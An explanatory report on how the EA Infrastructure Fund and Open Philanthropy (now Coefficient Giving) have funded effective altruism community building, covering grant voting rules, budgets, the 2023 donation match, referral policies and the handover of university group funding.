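# The EA Infrastructure Fund and Open Philanthropy's community growth grantmaking

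## The two funders and what each pays for

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) is a donor-supported fund that makes grants to strengthen the effective altruism community. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. The community relies on local groups, conferences, career advice, podcasts and research into which problems matter most. The EAIF is a small funder of this work. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a far larger one. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. For years, Open Philanthropy's community growth programme supported many of the same kinds of project as the EAIF, and Open Philanthropy sometimes gave money to the EAIF as well. Whether this left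 too few people in control of the community's funding depends partly on where each funder gets its money and how it decides what to support.

### The EA Infrastructure Fund

The EAIF is one of four funds within EA Funds, which collects donations and makes grants with them. The other three pay for direct work on animal welfare, global health and the long-term future. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA conferences, supports groups and hosts the EA Forum, launched EA Funds in 2017. EA Funds began to operate separately in 2020, although both remained legally part of the same charity, Effective Ventures. EA Funds' new director wrote in a spring 2026 post that it had rejoined CEA in mid-2025.

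The fund's stated purpose is to improve access to talent, capital and knowledge for projects that use EA principles. Besceli (2025), one of the fund's two managers at the time, sorted its grants by aim: making more people aware of EA ideas, helping people use those ideas to choose careers, raising money for EA-recommended charities, and supporting people already in the community. In 2024 the fund made 40 grants worth $1.4 million. Of that money, 29% went to services and infrastructure such as coworking spaces, 26% to EA groups and 18% to research. Most of the rest went to content, fundraising projects and community building around particular causes.

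Most of the fund's grants are modest. It gave EA Poland $5,000 to promote a donation platform, a podcast called Hear This Idea about $6,200, and Effective Altruism Australia $93,000 towards its first paid chief executive. Local groups usually get less than $93,000. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) counted 18 grants to EA groups over nine and a half months, totalling $456,780, or about $25,000 each. Some grants are larger, and Giving What We Can's donation page for the fund, *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, lists $280,265 for a start-up that advises very wealthy donors. The same page describes a remit covering global wellbeing, animals and longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority), along with work tied to no single cause.

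The fullest account of how an application becomes a grant comes from Michael Aird, then one of the fund's managers. He answered a set of emailed questions, and the person who had asked them posted his replies under the EA Infrastructure Fund's 2021 question session on the EA Forum. One manager, the primary evaluator, investigates the application and puts it up for a vote. The other managers have five days by default to give a score. The fund then takes a weighted average in which the primary evaluator's score counts twice and everybody else's counts once, and compares it with a threshold. If the primary evaluator gives a score *p* and *n* colleagues give scores *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the figure that has to clear the threshold is

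(2*p* + *v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ) / (2 + *n*).

When four people vote, the primary evaluator holds two-fifths of the weight. Aird wrote that usually only about two people voted, and with two voters the primary evaluator's share rises to two-thirds. If the primary evaluator then scores a grant one point above the threshold, the other voter can stop it only by scoring it more than two points below. Aird added that the outcome usually matched the primary evaluator's recommendation, though this may be due as much to agreement or deference among colleagues as to the weights.

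Managers also consulted about three outside people on an average successful application, and those with a conflict of interest recused themselves. A CEA adviser reviewed recommended grants before payment, though she rarely changed a decision. Aird estimated, without checking the figure, that evaluation took only about one hour for every $10,000 granted, which would mean about five hours for a $50,000 grant. His answers describe the fund around 2021, when it had different managers, and it is unclear whether the two managers of late 2025 kept the same weights.

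### Open Philanthropy's community growth programme

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The community growth programme drew on Open Philanthropy's "longtermist budget", the money it set aside for projects with a longtermist motive. Other teams used that budget to work directly on AI risk and biosecurity. Zabel and Rose (2022) wrote in *Open Phil’s longtermist EA movement-building team is hiring* that this team worked "at one level of indirection", trying to increase the number of people who would go on to work on such problems. They argued that longtermist causes had more money than they could use well, but too few people with the right motivation,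 background and skills. They cited estimates that only 2,000 to 3,000 people worldwide would describe themselves as significantly engaged with EA, and thought the number should be far larger. So the team funded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and CEA. It also paid for newer projects, including YouTube videos, outreach on university campuses and scholarships.

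This purpose is narrower than the EAIF's, even where the grants look alike. The EAIF can fund a Polish donation platform because it raises money for good charities. To fund a project, Open Philanthropy's team had to believe it would eventually bring people into work on the long-run future. The team occasionally made exceptions for projects with other aims when it thought they were valuable enough to the movement.

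The team's name has changed more than once, which makes its record hard to follow. Its formal title was "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", but in 2022 its staff called it the longtermist EA movement-building team. By 2024 it had become Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* gives the aim as increasing the number of people who try to prevent catastrophic events, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI. The name no longer mentions effective altruism, but the grants still cover it. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the page of a fund that lists the team's current leader as its staff, includes projects that strengthen the EA movement.

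Claire Zabel, who came to Open Philanthropy after working as a research analyst at GiveWell, led the team for most of this time. She ran it from 2018 to 2024, according to her Coefficient Giving profile, though her *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) dates the handover from Nick Beckstead, who had worked on the area part-time, to early 2019. For part of the period she also oversaw Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team. She now leads Short Timelines Special Projects, a Coefficient Giving team that looks for work that would help if transformative AI arrives soon. Eli Rose, who joined in 2020, leads the capacity building team, according to his Coefficient Giving profile.

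Open Philanthropy also had a separate community programme on the global health side. *New grantmaking program* (Robinson, 2022) announced it as a way to fund EA projects that fell outside the longtermist team's criteria. *Updates on Open Philanthropy’s Effective Giving & Careers Program* (Basnak and Snowden, 2025) reports that it had a budget of about $10 million a year and had committed $28 million, mostly to organisations that raise money for effective charities.

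### Many donors and one main donor

The EAIF has to keep a broad range of donors willing to give. Michelle Hutchinson, one of its managers in 2021, said in the fund's question session that this made her cautious. She wanted every grant to be "at least somewhat explicable to the majority of its donors", so she passed over some speculative projects that she might have funded with her own money. Another manager thought this standard was a little too strict and that it was enough for donors to endorse the fund's overall way of making decisions. Under either standard, donors' views limit what the fund can support. The fund also has to keep raising money. In late 2025 it held $1.3 million and expected to spend $0.4 million of that by the end of the year. Besceli calculated that it would have to raise another $1.9 million to give as much in 2026 as in 2025.

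It also depends on who applies. Besceli expected the split between types of project to stay roughly the same whether the fund gave out $1 million or $4 million in 2026, which suggests that the fund doesn't pick its priorities first and then look for people to carry them out. Staffing is part of the reason. The director of EA Funds wrote in 2026 that finding promising grantees and developing a strategy both need full-time attention, which part-time managers could not give, and admitted that some applicants had waited too long for decisions. The fund mostly waits for applications, but not entirely. In 2021 several managers wanted to spend more time seeking out projects, and Aird guessed that at least a tenth of successful applicants had applied after somebody specifically encouraged them.

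Open Philanthropy's team moved in the other direction early on. By 2022, Zabel wrote, it spent less time judging whether proposals were good enough and more time creating programmes for people to apply to. She had come to think that most of what the team wanted to fund would clear its funding bar (the expected value a project must reach) however long anyone studied it. The scarce resource was capable people's time, including her own staff's, so the team began to favour projects that saved time even when they cost more. Her example was scholarships, which achieved less per dollar than paying 80,000 Hours to advise people but took up hardly any of advisers' time. A fund that had to raise its budget each year from individual donors would find that choice harder to defend.

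Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) describes how the funder's AI staff have since gone further. They identify a gap in the field, decide what organisation should fill it, recruit a founder and help the new project start. They closed one open call for proposals to make time for this, though they still fund some unsolicited proposals.

Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* says it is "increasingly incorrect" to think of the organisation as a single funder deciding from the top. The next year, these donors supplied roughly a fifth, or over $200 million out of more than $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Good Ventures still supplied the other four-fifths or so.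 The other donors are large ones, unlike the individuals who give to the EAIF through a website.

Despite their difference in size, the two funders have had similarly small numbers of people decide on a grant. After Coefficient Giving simplified its approvals for AI and biosecurity grants in 2026, a typical one needed active sign-off from one person besides its main investigator. When Aird was at the EAIF, about two people usually voted on a grant.

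### How far apart they are in size

By late November 2025 the EAIF had made 34 grants that year, worth $2.4 million, and it expected to reach $2.8 million by the end of December. According to Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, its global catastrophic risks division expected to allocate around $1 billion in 2026, more than 350 times the EAIF's expected total for 2025. The same advertisement puts the average grantmaker's responsibility at over $10 million a year, several times the EAIF's annual total.

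Most of the billion does not fund community building, however. Besides capacity building, the division covers technical AI safety research, AI policy, biosecurity and Zabel's new team. The total has also outgrown the forecast. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a Coefficient Giving update from later in 2026, reports that technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding were on track for more than $1 billion, up from $351 million in 2025, before counting biosecurity.

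A fair comparison would use the capacity building team's own budget, but no annual total later than early 2022 appears to be public. Zabel gave the earlier figures: about $17 million committed in 2019, $26 million in 2020, $60 million in 2021, and more than $65 million in the first months of 2022, though parts of those last grants were not yet settled. The 2021 figure is about 21 times what the EAIF expected to give in 2025. By some point before the 2025 renaming, the team had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million in total, or roughly $350,000 each, compared with an EAIF average of about $70,000 in 2025. Coefficient Giving's newer fund page lists over 250 grants and $400 million, but these were probably counted differently, since the organisation now places much capacity building under its AI fund.

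Good Ventures' list of grants on global catastrophic risks includes $25.6 million in June 2025 for BlueDot Impact, a capacity building team grantee that runs online courses on AI. That is about nine times what the EAIF expected to spend that year. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and other routes into the field, has since announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years.

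## How Open Philanthropy's money reached the fund

Open Philanthropy gave part of its EA community funding to the EAIF, which then chose the final recipients. In 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied about $8.4 million, or 84%, of the roughly $10 million that the EAIF received, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). Linch and calebp are the forum names of Linch Zhang, who handled communications for EA Funds, and Caleb Parikh, who led it. They put Open Philanthropy's share at 40% of the $7.4 million received by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the EA Funds fund for work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks.

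Open Philanthropy gave the fund money to grant to others, paid towards its running costs and, for six months, matched other people's donations. From 2026 there is also a separate pot of money for local groups.

### Grants for regranting

Open Philanthropy's first grant on record gave CEA $500,000 for the EAIF to regrant. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* dates it to October 2021. Two much larger grants followed in February 2022, totalling $7,783,000 over two years. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* lists them as support for both the EAIF and the LTFF, without dividing the money between the two. Open Philanthropy later gave another $4,929,000 to the EAIF alone.

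Based on the 2022 percentages, Open Philanthropy gave the two funds about $11.4 million that year, more than the February grants could have supplied. The later $4.9 million grant brings the total to $12.7 million, so it probably also fell in 2022. If so, the EAIF received about $3.5 million of the February money in the first year, and the LTFF about $3 million.

Two more awards covered both regranting and operating costs. Good Ventures lists $3,150,000 for EA Funds, of which $150,000 was for operating costs and the rest was for the two funds to regrant. This award is probably the "May 2023 support" mentioned on a second Good Ventures page, titled *Effective Altruism Funds*, which lists a further $5,026,513 in December 2023. Together with two grants solely for operating costs, these awards come to about $22.6 million, but only $5.4 million was for the EAIF alone.

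The grants came with few restrictions, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023), but they created a problem for other donors. If somebody gave the EAIF an extra dollar, Open Philanthropy could give the fund a dollar less and spend it on its own projects. A donor who preferred the EAIF's judgement to Open Philanthropy's might then, in effect, be paying for Open Philanthropy's choices. Linch and calebp gave this as a reason to replace fixed grants with matching grants.

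### Running costs

Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds $573,000 for operating expenses, mainly the salaries of staff who worked on technology and grant logistics. It apparently gave this money in November 2022, because it gives that date for the support that preceded its next operating grants. Those later grants were worth $602,000, and Good Ventures' *EA Funds* dates them to January 2025.

In 2023 EA Funds put its operating costs at about $700,000 a year for all four funds, mostly for the LTFF and EAIF. The $573,000 and the $150,000 from the mixed award total $723,000, or about one year's costs. That fits calebp's statement that Open Philanthropy had covered the entire operations budget over the previous year. Between 60% and 80% of operating spending went to Effective Ventures for legal work, technology and paying out grants. The rest covered Parikh's salary, contractors, and grantmakers who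 charged for their time, at $60 an hour. Many other grantmakers worked for free.

These sums are small beside the regranting money, but they allowed EA Funds to pass all public donations on to grantees. Linch and calebp considered charging donors for overheads instead and suggested that each of the two funds contribute about $400,000 a year. They thought this would still leave 94% to 97% of donations for grants, but that estimate assumed a fund giving away many millions of dollars. A $400,000 charge would have equalled more than a quarter of the $1.4 million that the EAIF granted in 2024. Some costs fall when a fund makes fewer grants, but the EAIF still had a greater need for outside money to cover its overheads as it shrank.

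### The two-for-one match

In August 2023, EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would stop making fixed grants to the EAIF and the LTFF. For the next six months, Open Philanthropy would instead give $2 for every $1 that other people donated to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. EA Funds announced at the same time that the chairs of both funds would step down because they also worked for Open Philanthropy.

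calebp expected the EAIF to receive about $67,000 a month in donations, which the match would turn into about $200,000. He thought that the fund could usefully spend $800,000 a month. That left $600,000 a month uncovered, or $3.6 million over the six months. Since each further dollar would bring in two more, an extra $1.2 million in donations would close the gap.

| Over six months | Donations | Match | Total | Compared with a need of $4.8M |
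|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected donations only | $0.4M | $0.8M | $1.2M | $3.6M short |
| Enough to meet the need | $1.6M | $3.2M | $4.8M | met |
| Enough to use the whole match | $1.75M | $3.5M | $5.25M | $0.45M over |

Linch and calebp explained that they based their rough estimate of the fund's need on how much of the EAIF's past spending they believed would clear Open Philanthropy's bar for community building projects. The estimate of what an independent EAIF should spend therefore still used Open Philanthropy's standard. Linch and calebp had only brief input from Open Philanthropy and had not checked whether it agreed.

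Zabel wrote part of the announcement on Open Philanthropy's behalf. She wanted the funds to depend less on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them and to have time to find other supporters. The match would "amplify the impact of non-Open Phil people" who had looked at the funds and thought them worth supporting, and she warned against reading the match as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy did think, based on past experience, that the funds had reasonable processes and had often found valuable projects that it had not come across itself.

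Open Philanthropy would not match donors who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to EA, longtermist and related causes. Zabel reasoned that matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on the community's existing major funders.

She also wrote that the matching money would otherwise probably go to other projects in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio. How much the match was worth to a donor therefore depended on what that donor thought of the portfolio. Zhang worked through two cases in the comments on the fundraising post, using the LTFF as his example. Let *v* be the value of a dollar in Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants, compared with a dollar in the fund. A donated dollar moves two of Open Philanthropy's dollars from one to the other, so its total value is

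1 + 2(1 − *v*).

If Open Philanthropy's other grants are 90% as good as the fund's, the donation is worth 1.2 times its face value. If they are 10% as good, it is worth 2.8 times. If they are equally good, the match adds nothing, and if they are more than one and a half times as good, the donation does harm. The donors with the most to gain from the match were those who most preferred the fund's choices to Open Philanthropy's, which suits Zabel's purpose well.

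The design was weaker as a way to reduce financial dependence. Because Open Philanthropy matched donations two to one, it still supplied two-thirds of all matched money, however many people donated. Outside donors now decided how much of the $3.5 million the EAIF received, but Open Philanthropy had chosen the rate, the ceiling and the end date. It also made the match conditional on the funds operating broadly as they had before. That condition is in tension with one benefit calebp hoped for, the freedom to pursue work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. The funds could do such work, but might have to use unmatched money.

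### How much of the match the EAIF used

By September 13 the EAIF had about $500,000 in donations and firm promises, or $1.5 million after matching. Giving then slowed, and on December 21 Zhang reported that the fund had used only $1.3 million of the $3.5 million match on offer, while the LTFF had filled its match. About $2 million was still available in mid-January, according to *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* (Tom, 2024), and the match was due to close on February 2. The fund's later accounts list about $1.2 million from individual donors since the end of August 2023, of which Open Philanthropy matched about $1 million. Open Philanthropy therefore paid the EAIF roughly $2 million and left about $1.5 million of its offer unspent.

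The LTFF had some advantages. It started with nearly twice the expected donations, and it had published examples of projects that extra money would support. Zhang admitted in September that the EAIF had no good public information of that kind yet. The EAIF had also lost its chair and was still rethinking what it offered donors.

Outside donors gave $1.2 million over about nine months, about twice as much per month as EA Funds had forecast. That is a yearly rate of $1.6 million, the same as in 2022. Open Philanthropy's share of the EAIF's income fell from 84% to about 63% over this period because Open Philanthropy gave less.

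The EAIF spent far less than the $800,000 a month it had said it could use. Between mid-June 2023 and the end of March 2024, it approved about $1.39 million in grants, or $146,000 a month, and it later reported $2.3 million in reserves. A shortage of donations can't fully explain the low spending. The fund had no permanent chair and mostly part-time managers, so it may have lacked people to find and assess projects as much as it lacked money.

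### Was the match an exit grant?

Under the fundraising post by Linch and calebp, Parikh argued that Open Philanthropy's past grants and the match itself were some evidence that it valued the funds above its other options. A commenter called MichaelStJules replied that Open Philanthropy also wanted to fund them less in future. On this view, the match resembled the last large grant Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its criminal justice reform work, after concluding that the work no longer met its bar.

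MichaelStJules gave reasons to take this seriously, but offered them as one possible interpretation based on limited knowledge. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for longtermist grants, and about half of its earlier ones would no longer have qualified. It might simply have preferred to choose projects itself. The departing chairs would also have more time for their jobs at Open Philanthropy. No one in the thread answered directly.

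Later events partly fit the exit reading, since Open Philanthropy did stop paying for the EAIF's grants. Under the terms announced in August 2023, it had made no commitment beyond six months, and any later match might be at a lower rate. But it kept paying EA Funds' operating costs, which would be odd if it thought the funds were not worth running. Its staff had also approached EA Funds about separation and helped to plan it. The two explanations are compatible, because Open Philanthropy could have wanted an independent EAIF to exist and still thought its next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

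### The Community Building Grants

Since 2018, CEA's Groups team has run the Community Building Grants, which pay for professional EA groups in particular cities and countries. *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (Naomi N, 2026) announced that EA Funds is taking over the evaluation of these grants during 2026. Coefficient Giving's money for the grants will stay separate from the EAIF's and will not count towards the funds the EAIF raises. The programme supports eleven groups in 2026, including EA Germany, EA NYC and AI Safety India, and is closed to new applicants. Other city and national groups can apply to the EAIF.

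Naomi N gave no total for the programme. Longterm Wiki lists a £240,000 (about $323,000) grant from Open Philanthropy to the Groups team in September 2024, but this is only a rough guide to the total because the team also had other work.

The new director of EA Funds wrote in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that the next head of the EAIF would also oversee the Community Building Grants, as a separate programme with its own funding sources. CEA was still recruiting for the role in the summer, and its advertisement on The Impact Job accepted applications until August 10.

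Separate accounts stop Coefficient Giving's money from making the EAIF look better supported by donors than it is, but the two sets of grant decisions are still not independent. The EAIF has itself helped pay for offices for EA Netherlands and EA Norway, a conference in Sweden and the salary of EA Australia's chief executive, and the EA groups in all four countries are on the 2026 Community Building Grants list. Whoever decides how much Coefficient Giving money such a group receives will also know how much it still needs from the EAIF.

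### Does Open Philanthropy still pay for grants?

Shortly before EA Funds rejoined CEA in mid-2025, the two organisations' leaders, Caleb, Zach and Oscar, wrote in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that Open Philanthropy funded EA Funds' operations but not its grantmaking. They did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. The operating support would continue through Open Philanthropy's funding of CEA. That makes it harder to trace, because Open Philanthropy's grants to CEA are so much larger. One was for $23,153,562, about 33 times EA Funds' previous annual spending on operations. The leaders hoped to cover more of the operating costs from other sources, and had already had some success with the Animal Welfare Fund.

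They also said that CEA would not use its operating money for grants by EA Funds, with one possible exception for EA groups. The 2025 position still seems accurate for the EAIF's own budget. No Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving grant for the EAIF to regrant appears to be public after December 2023, and in 2026 the director still described EA Funds as a channel for individual donations. The position will stop being accurate for EA Funds as a whole once the Community Building Grants move there, because EA Funds staff will again decide on grants funded by Coefficient Giving, though only for a closed list of groups.

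## How applicants were divided and referred

The EAIF and Open Philanthropy made overlapping grants, so they needed a way to decide which of them should consider each applicant. In early 2021 the EAIF left this mostly to its managers' judgement. It later wrote down a few rules, and in 2022 it began referring whole categories of applicants to Open Philanthropy.

### Informal rules in 2021

In emailed answers posted under the EA Infrastructure Fund's question session, Aird wrote that the grants he had helped evaluate ranged from about $5,000 to about $400,000. He said people could apply for more, but he thought it would often make more sense for another funder, which he didn't name, to evaluate larger requests.

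Jonas Vollmer, then executive director of EA Funds, said at the EA Infrastructure Fund's session that the managers could always refer a grant to a private funder if it was "too weird" for a broad range of donors. He therefore tried to decide whether a project deserved money before considering whether the EAIF or a large donor should supply it. Hutchinson thought the existence of other funders was a reason for caution, because somebody else would probably fund a promising project she turned down, but nobody could cancel a harmful grant she had made.

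The fund also referred people to private donors when its public reporting made a grant difficult, according to *May 2021* (EA Funds, 2021). Some managers had their own contacts. Buck Shlegeris said in the question session that he knew funders who were "basically always happy to fund things that I want them to fund". For him, the main advantage of working for the EAIF was seeing applications he would otherwise have missed. The fund's published grants are therefore an incomplete record of what its managers got funded.

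Open Philanthropy came up in the session mainly as a possible donor. A commenter asked whether very large donors such as Open Philanthropy were making a mistake by not giving the EAIF and LTFF more. Someone, apparently Vollmer, replied that nobody had made a mistake so far, but they would be making one if they didn't allocate more that year. None of the managers described a rule for sending applicants to Open Philanthropy.

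Referrals continued after 2021. When calebp announced the separation from Open Philanthropy in 2023, he warned that the EAIF and LTFF would have to reject some promising applications and might try to refer them elsewhere. No count of referrals in either direction appears to be public, so there is no way to tell how many of these applicants found funding.

### Applicants with Open Philanthropy grants

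Once Open Philanthropy began to fund the EAIF's grants, an organisation that applied to both could receive more of Open Philanthropy's money than Open Philanthropy intended. The two funders might also duplicate each other's evaluations. In December 2021, EAIF managers Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues tentatively decided that, by default, the fund would not support an organisation that had a grant from Open Philanthropy and planned to ask Open Philanthropy for more.

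The EAIF's managers allowed exceptions for urgent, unexpected opportunities that needed a small or medium grant, and for work that Open Philanthropy's grant did not cover. The default did not apply to individuals, such as people on Open Philanthropy's fellowships. The managers also saw an argument against the default, that organisations with large budgets should ideally have several funders, each paying a fair share. If Open Philanthropy left part of a budget unfunded so that others would contribute, the EAIF's default could defeat that purpose.

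Brian Wang, commenting on calebp's 2023 announcement, understood the rule more broadly. He wrote that people who had received Open Philanthropy money, or might receive it in future, were by default ineligible for both the EAIF and the LTFF. He asked whether the separation would change this and seems to have received no public answer. He was only partly right about the EAIF. Its 2021 rule covered only organisations that planned to seek renewal, so a group that had lost its Open Philanthropy funding could still apply.

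Some projects had support from both funders. In mid-2021 the EAIF gave the forecasting platform Metaculus $234,543, and another $73,500 about two months later. The money was partly to help Metaculus continue and improve its forecasting tournaments, including one on AI progress and a series on animal welfare that it ran with Open Philanthropy. Daniel and colleagues gave no figure for Open Philanthropy's contribution. More recently, the EAIF paid EA Netherlands, which Coefficient Giving supports through the Community Building Grants, to develop five to ten rationality workshops.

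### University groups move to Open Philanthropy

The EAIF stopped funding university groups soon after it started. In May 2021 it began handling applications from organisers of local, national and university groups in places that CEA's Community Building Grants didn't cover. By the end of the year it planned to assess local groups of every kind, including those focused on animals, rationality or existential risk. Daniel and colleagues thought most of what the fund had learned about community building would be useful whatever a group's topic.

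In August 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund stopped accepting most applications from university groups, with immediate effect. It told organisers to apply to one of three programmes:

- Open Philanthropy's new University Organizer Fellowship, for organisers' pay and group expenses
- CEA's Group Support Funding, for expenses only
- CEA's University Group Accelerator Program, for money and guidance for new groups

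It would send animal welfare groups to the Animal Welfare Fund, and it promised to direct anyone who applied to the EAIF by mistake to a more suitable funder.

Max Daniel, the fund's chair, and Emma Williamson, who handled most of the group applications, wrote the explanation. The fund had been short of staff time for several months and had struggled to recruit, so they wanted to withdraw from areas that other funders covered well. They also agreed with Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy that student organisers have an outsized effect on the community's culture. They thought decisions about these organisers were important enough to need a funder with time for strategy, which the EAIF lacked. They expected Open Philanthropy to be stricter and thought this was probably right, but admitted that their view involved "some amount of deferral", because they had done little strategic thinking of their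 own about university groups.

They expected some drawbacks. Open Philanthropy would not hold the monthly check-ins with organisers that the EAIF had held. Some applicants might find it more daunting to apply to a funder that also decided on many other grants. The move would also put more decisions with one funder, making correlated mistakes more likely.

Students could still ask the EAIF for money to build skills or buy a laptop, and the fund would consider retreats and other projects that involved several universities. It also remained open to applications from organisations that supported groups, such as the Global Challenges Project, and from city and national groups, though it advised those eligible for Community Building Grants to try CEA first.

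Open Philanthropy's programme was broader than the one it replaced. Bergal and Zabel wanted to fund groups on AI safety, forecasting and rationality as well as EA, at any university in the world. They paid for the programme from the longtermist budget but welcomed EA groups that focused mainly on present-day problems. Open Philanthropy did not mentor the groups it funded, and referred them to CEA and others for mentoring.

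Bergal looked for organisers who were truth-seeking, understood their group's subject, cared about the group and had adequate social skills. She was wary of ambitious organisers with a weak grasp of the ideas, because they might misrepresent those ideas to many people. She relaxed her standards somewhat for organisers far from existing EA communities, where a better organiser was less likely to come along soon.

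### Why the acceptance rates are hard to compare

The EA Infrastructure Fund put its acceptance rate for university groups at just under 85% and Open Philanthropy's at about 68%. If both funders had considered the same applicants, Open Philanthropy would have rejected about one in five of those the EAIF accepted.

But the two funders did not consider the same applicants. Open Philanthropy accepted a wider range of groups and had only recently opened its programme, while the EAIF's figure came from its earlier applicants. Acceptance rates can also change quickly within one fund. The EAIF as a whole approved 26 of 58 applications (45%) in its first round of 2021, then 71% between May and August. Both rates exclude applications that the EAIF rejected without a full evaluation. It did not explain whether the 85% figure also excludes them.

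Open Philanthropy's own figure was also lower than 68%. Bergal and Zabel reported earlier in August 2022 that they had offered funding to 47 (60%) of the 78 organisers they had evaluated directly. To reach 68% through new decisions alone, Open Philanthropy would have had to accept the next 19 organisers in a row. More likely, the two figures are based on different counts, perhaps of groups in one case and individual organisers in the other. Open Philanthropy probably had a higher bar, since the EAIF's managers expected one and Bergal described high standards, but these percentages can't show how much higher.

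### From Open Philanthropy to CEA and Kairos

Open Philanthropy handled funding applications from EA university groups for about two and a half years. In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) announced that it would stop accepting them after December 31, 2024, and that CEA would take over. Rose's team had seen its portfolio grow and often wanted to move programmes of small grants elsewhere. CEA already mentored the groups' organisers and ran retreats for them, so it knew more about what was happening in the groups. The EAIF had made much the same argument in 2022, when it passed responsibility for university groups to Open Philanthropy because it lacked the time to think about them properly.

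Open Philanthropy kept AI safety groups for the time being, but it stopped offering new stipends to undergraduate organisers of any kind of group, a decision Rose called difficult. Its surveys had found that stipends increased organisers' motivation and working hours, and that a few could not have organised without one. The surveys had also found that other students often had a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments.

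The commenter Habryka objected that Open Philanthropy was choosing less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal. Another commenter, David T, replied that the surveys showed only that paid organisers did more, not that paying them was the best use of the money. He added that stipends could make it harder for a group to appeal to students' altruism. Neither argument solves the problem for students who have to earn money during term, and several commenters worried that only better-off students would be able to organise.

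The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) took on group expenses and set amounts for particular items, whereas Open Philanthropy had been more flexible. It had already taken over the two full-time EA university organisers that summer. It did not take on pay for part-time organisers but said it would look into this. When a commenter asked whether organisers who needed a salary should try the EAIF, CEA's Joris Pijpers replied that he had not yet fully discussed this with the fund and encouraged those organisers to apply to Open Philanthropy before the deadline.

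In 2022 the EAIF assured organisers that they could still get money for anything it had been willing to fund if they applied elsewhere. That stopped being true for part-time pay at the end of 2024. EA Funds staff had suggested in 2023 that the EAIF might support university groups again, but no arrangement was ready when Open Philanthropy left.

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy passed responsibility for funding AI safety groups to Kairos. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship offered funding and mentoring together, though experienced organisers could apply for funding alone. Kairos planned to keep a similar standard for applicants and similar funding levels, with slightly different criteria. Because Kairos has large grants from Coefficient Giving, the change probably affected who chose the groups more than where the money came from. Pathfinder is only for groups focused on AI safety or policy, which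 left university forecasting and rationality clubs without an obvious successor to Open Philanthropy's programme.

| Type of support | Mid-2021 to August 2022 | To the end of 2024 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time pay for EA organisers | EAIF | Open Philanthropy | No regular programme at first |
| Expenses of EA groups | CEA | Open Philanthropy or CEA | CEA |
| AI safety groups | EAIF | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy, then Kairos |

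### The EAIF's principles-first scope

While responsibility for university groups was shifting, the EAIF was also narrowing its purpose. In late 2023, it said in *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* that it would probably focus on "principles-first EA", which means helping people reason about how to do the most good without steering them towards a cause chosen in advance.

Harris (2024), in *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for*, wrote that the fund wanted research that helps people prioritise between causes, and communities built around altruism that is impartial, ambitious and sensitive to the scale of problems. It also wanted infrastructure for these aims, especially tools and training that improve people's reasoning.

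A project that recruits people for a single cause fits this scope poorly. It would usually have a stronger case for funding from the LTFF, the Animal Welfare Fund or Open Philanthropy, whose capacity building team was by then focusing on AI and biosecurity. The EAIF and Open Philanthropy therefore had less reason to compete for the same projects than in 2021, when the EAIF had planned to assess groups devoted to existential risk.

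However, the boundary was loose. Harris told applicants that they didn't need to be fully principles-first and should apply if in doubt. In 2024 the fund spent $86,574, or 6% of its grant money, on community building for particular causes or career paths, according to Besceli.

Harris also gave clearer guidance on grant size than Aird had in 2021. He said most past grants had been between about $10,000 and $200,000. The fund would hesitate over anything much above $500,000, and would probably encourage people who wanted more than $1 million to apply elsewhere, such as to Open Philanthropy.

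### When Open Philanthropy stepped back

In January 2024, Tom described significant funding constraints at the EAIF. By November, the fund had $3.3 million and no significant need for more, according to the EA Infrastructure Fund (2024). The $3.3 million would cover more than two years of grants at its 2024 rate. The fund's best guess for 2025 was $2.5 million, with an 80% chance of between $1 million and $4 million.

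The fund looked for more applicants because it had money to spare. Good Ventures had recently decided to stop supporting certain areas through Open Philanthropy, and Harris offered to replace part of the lost funding. He thought rationality programmes and outreach to people under 18 were the affected areas that most obviously suited the EAIF.

By May 2025 the EA Infrastructure Fund was short of money again. It said this was partly because Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from some areas, so established organisations that might now struggle to find funding had begun to apply. One of them received $393,510, more than the $375,700 the fund had given to all EA groups in 2024. The fund did not name the organisation, which it said had worked closely with hundreds of participants, some of whom had gone on to publish AI alignment papers at leading conferences.

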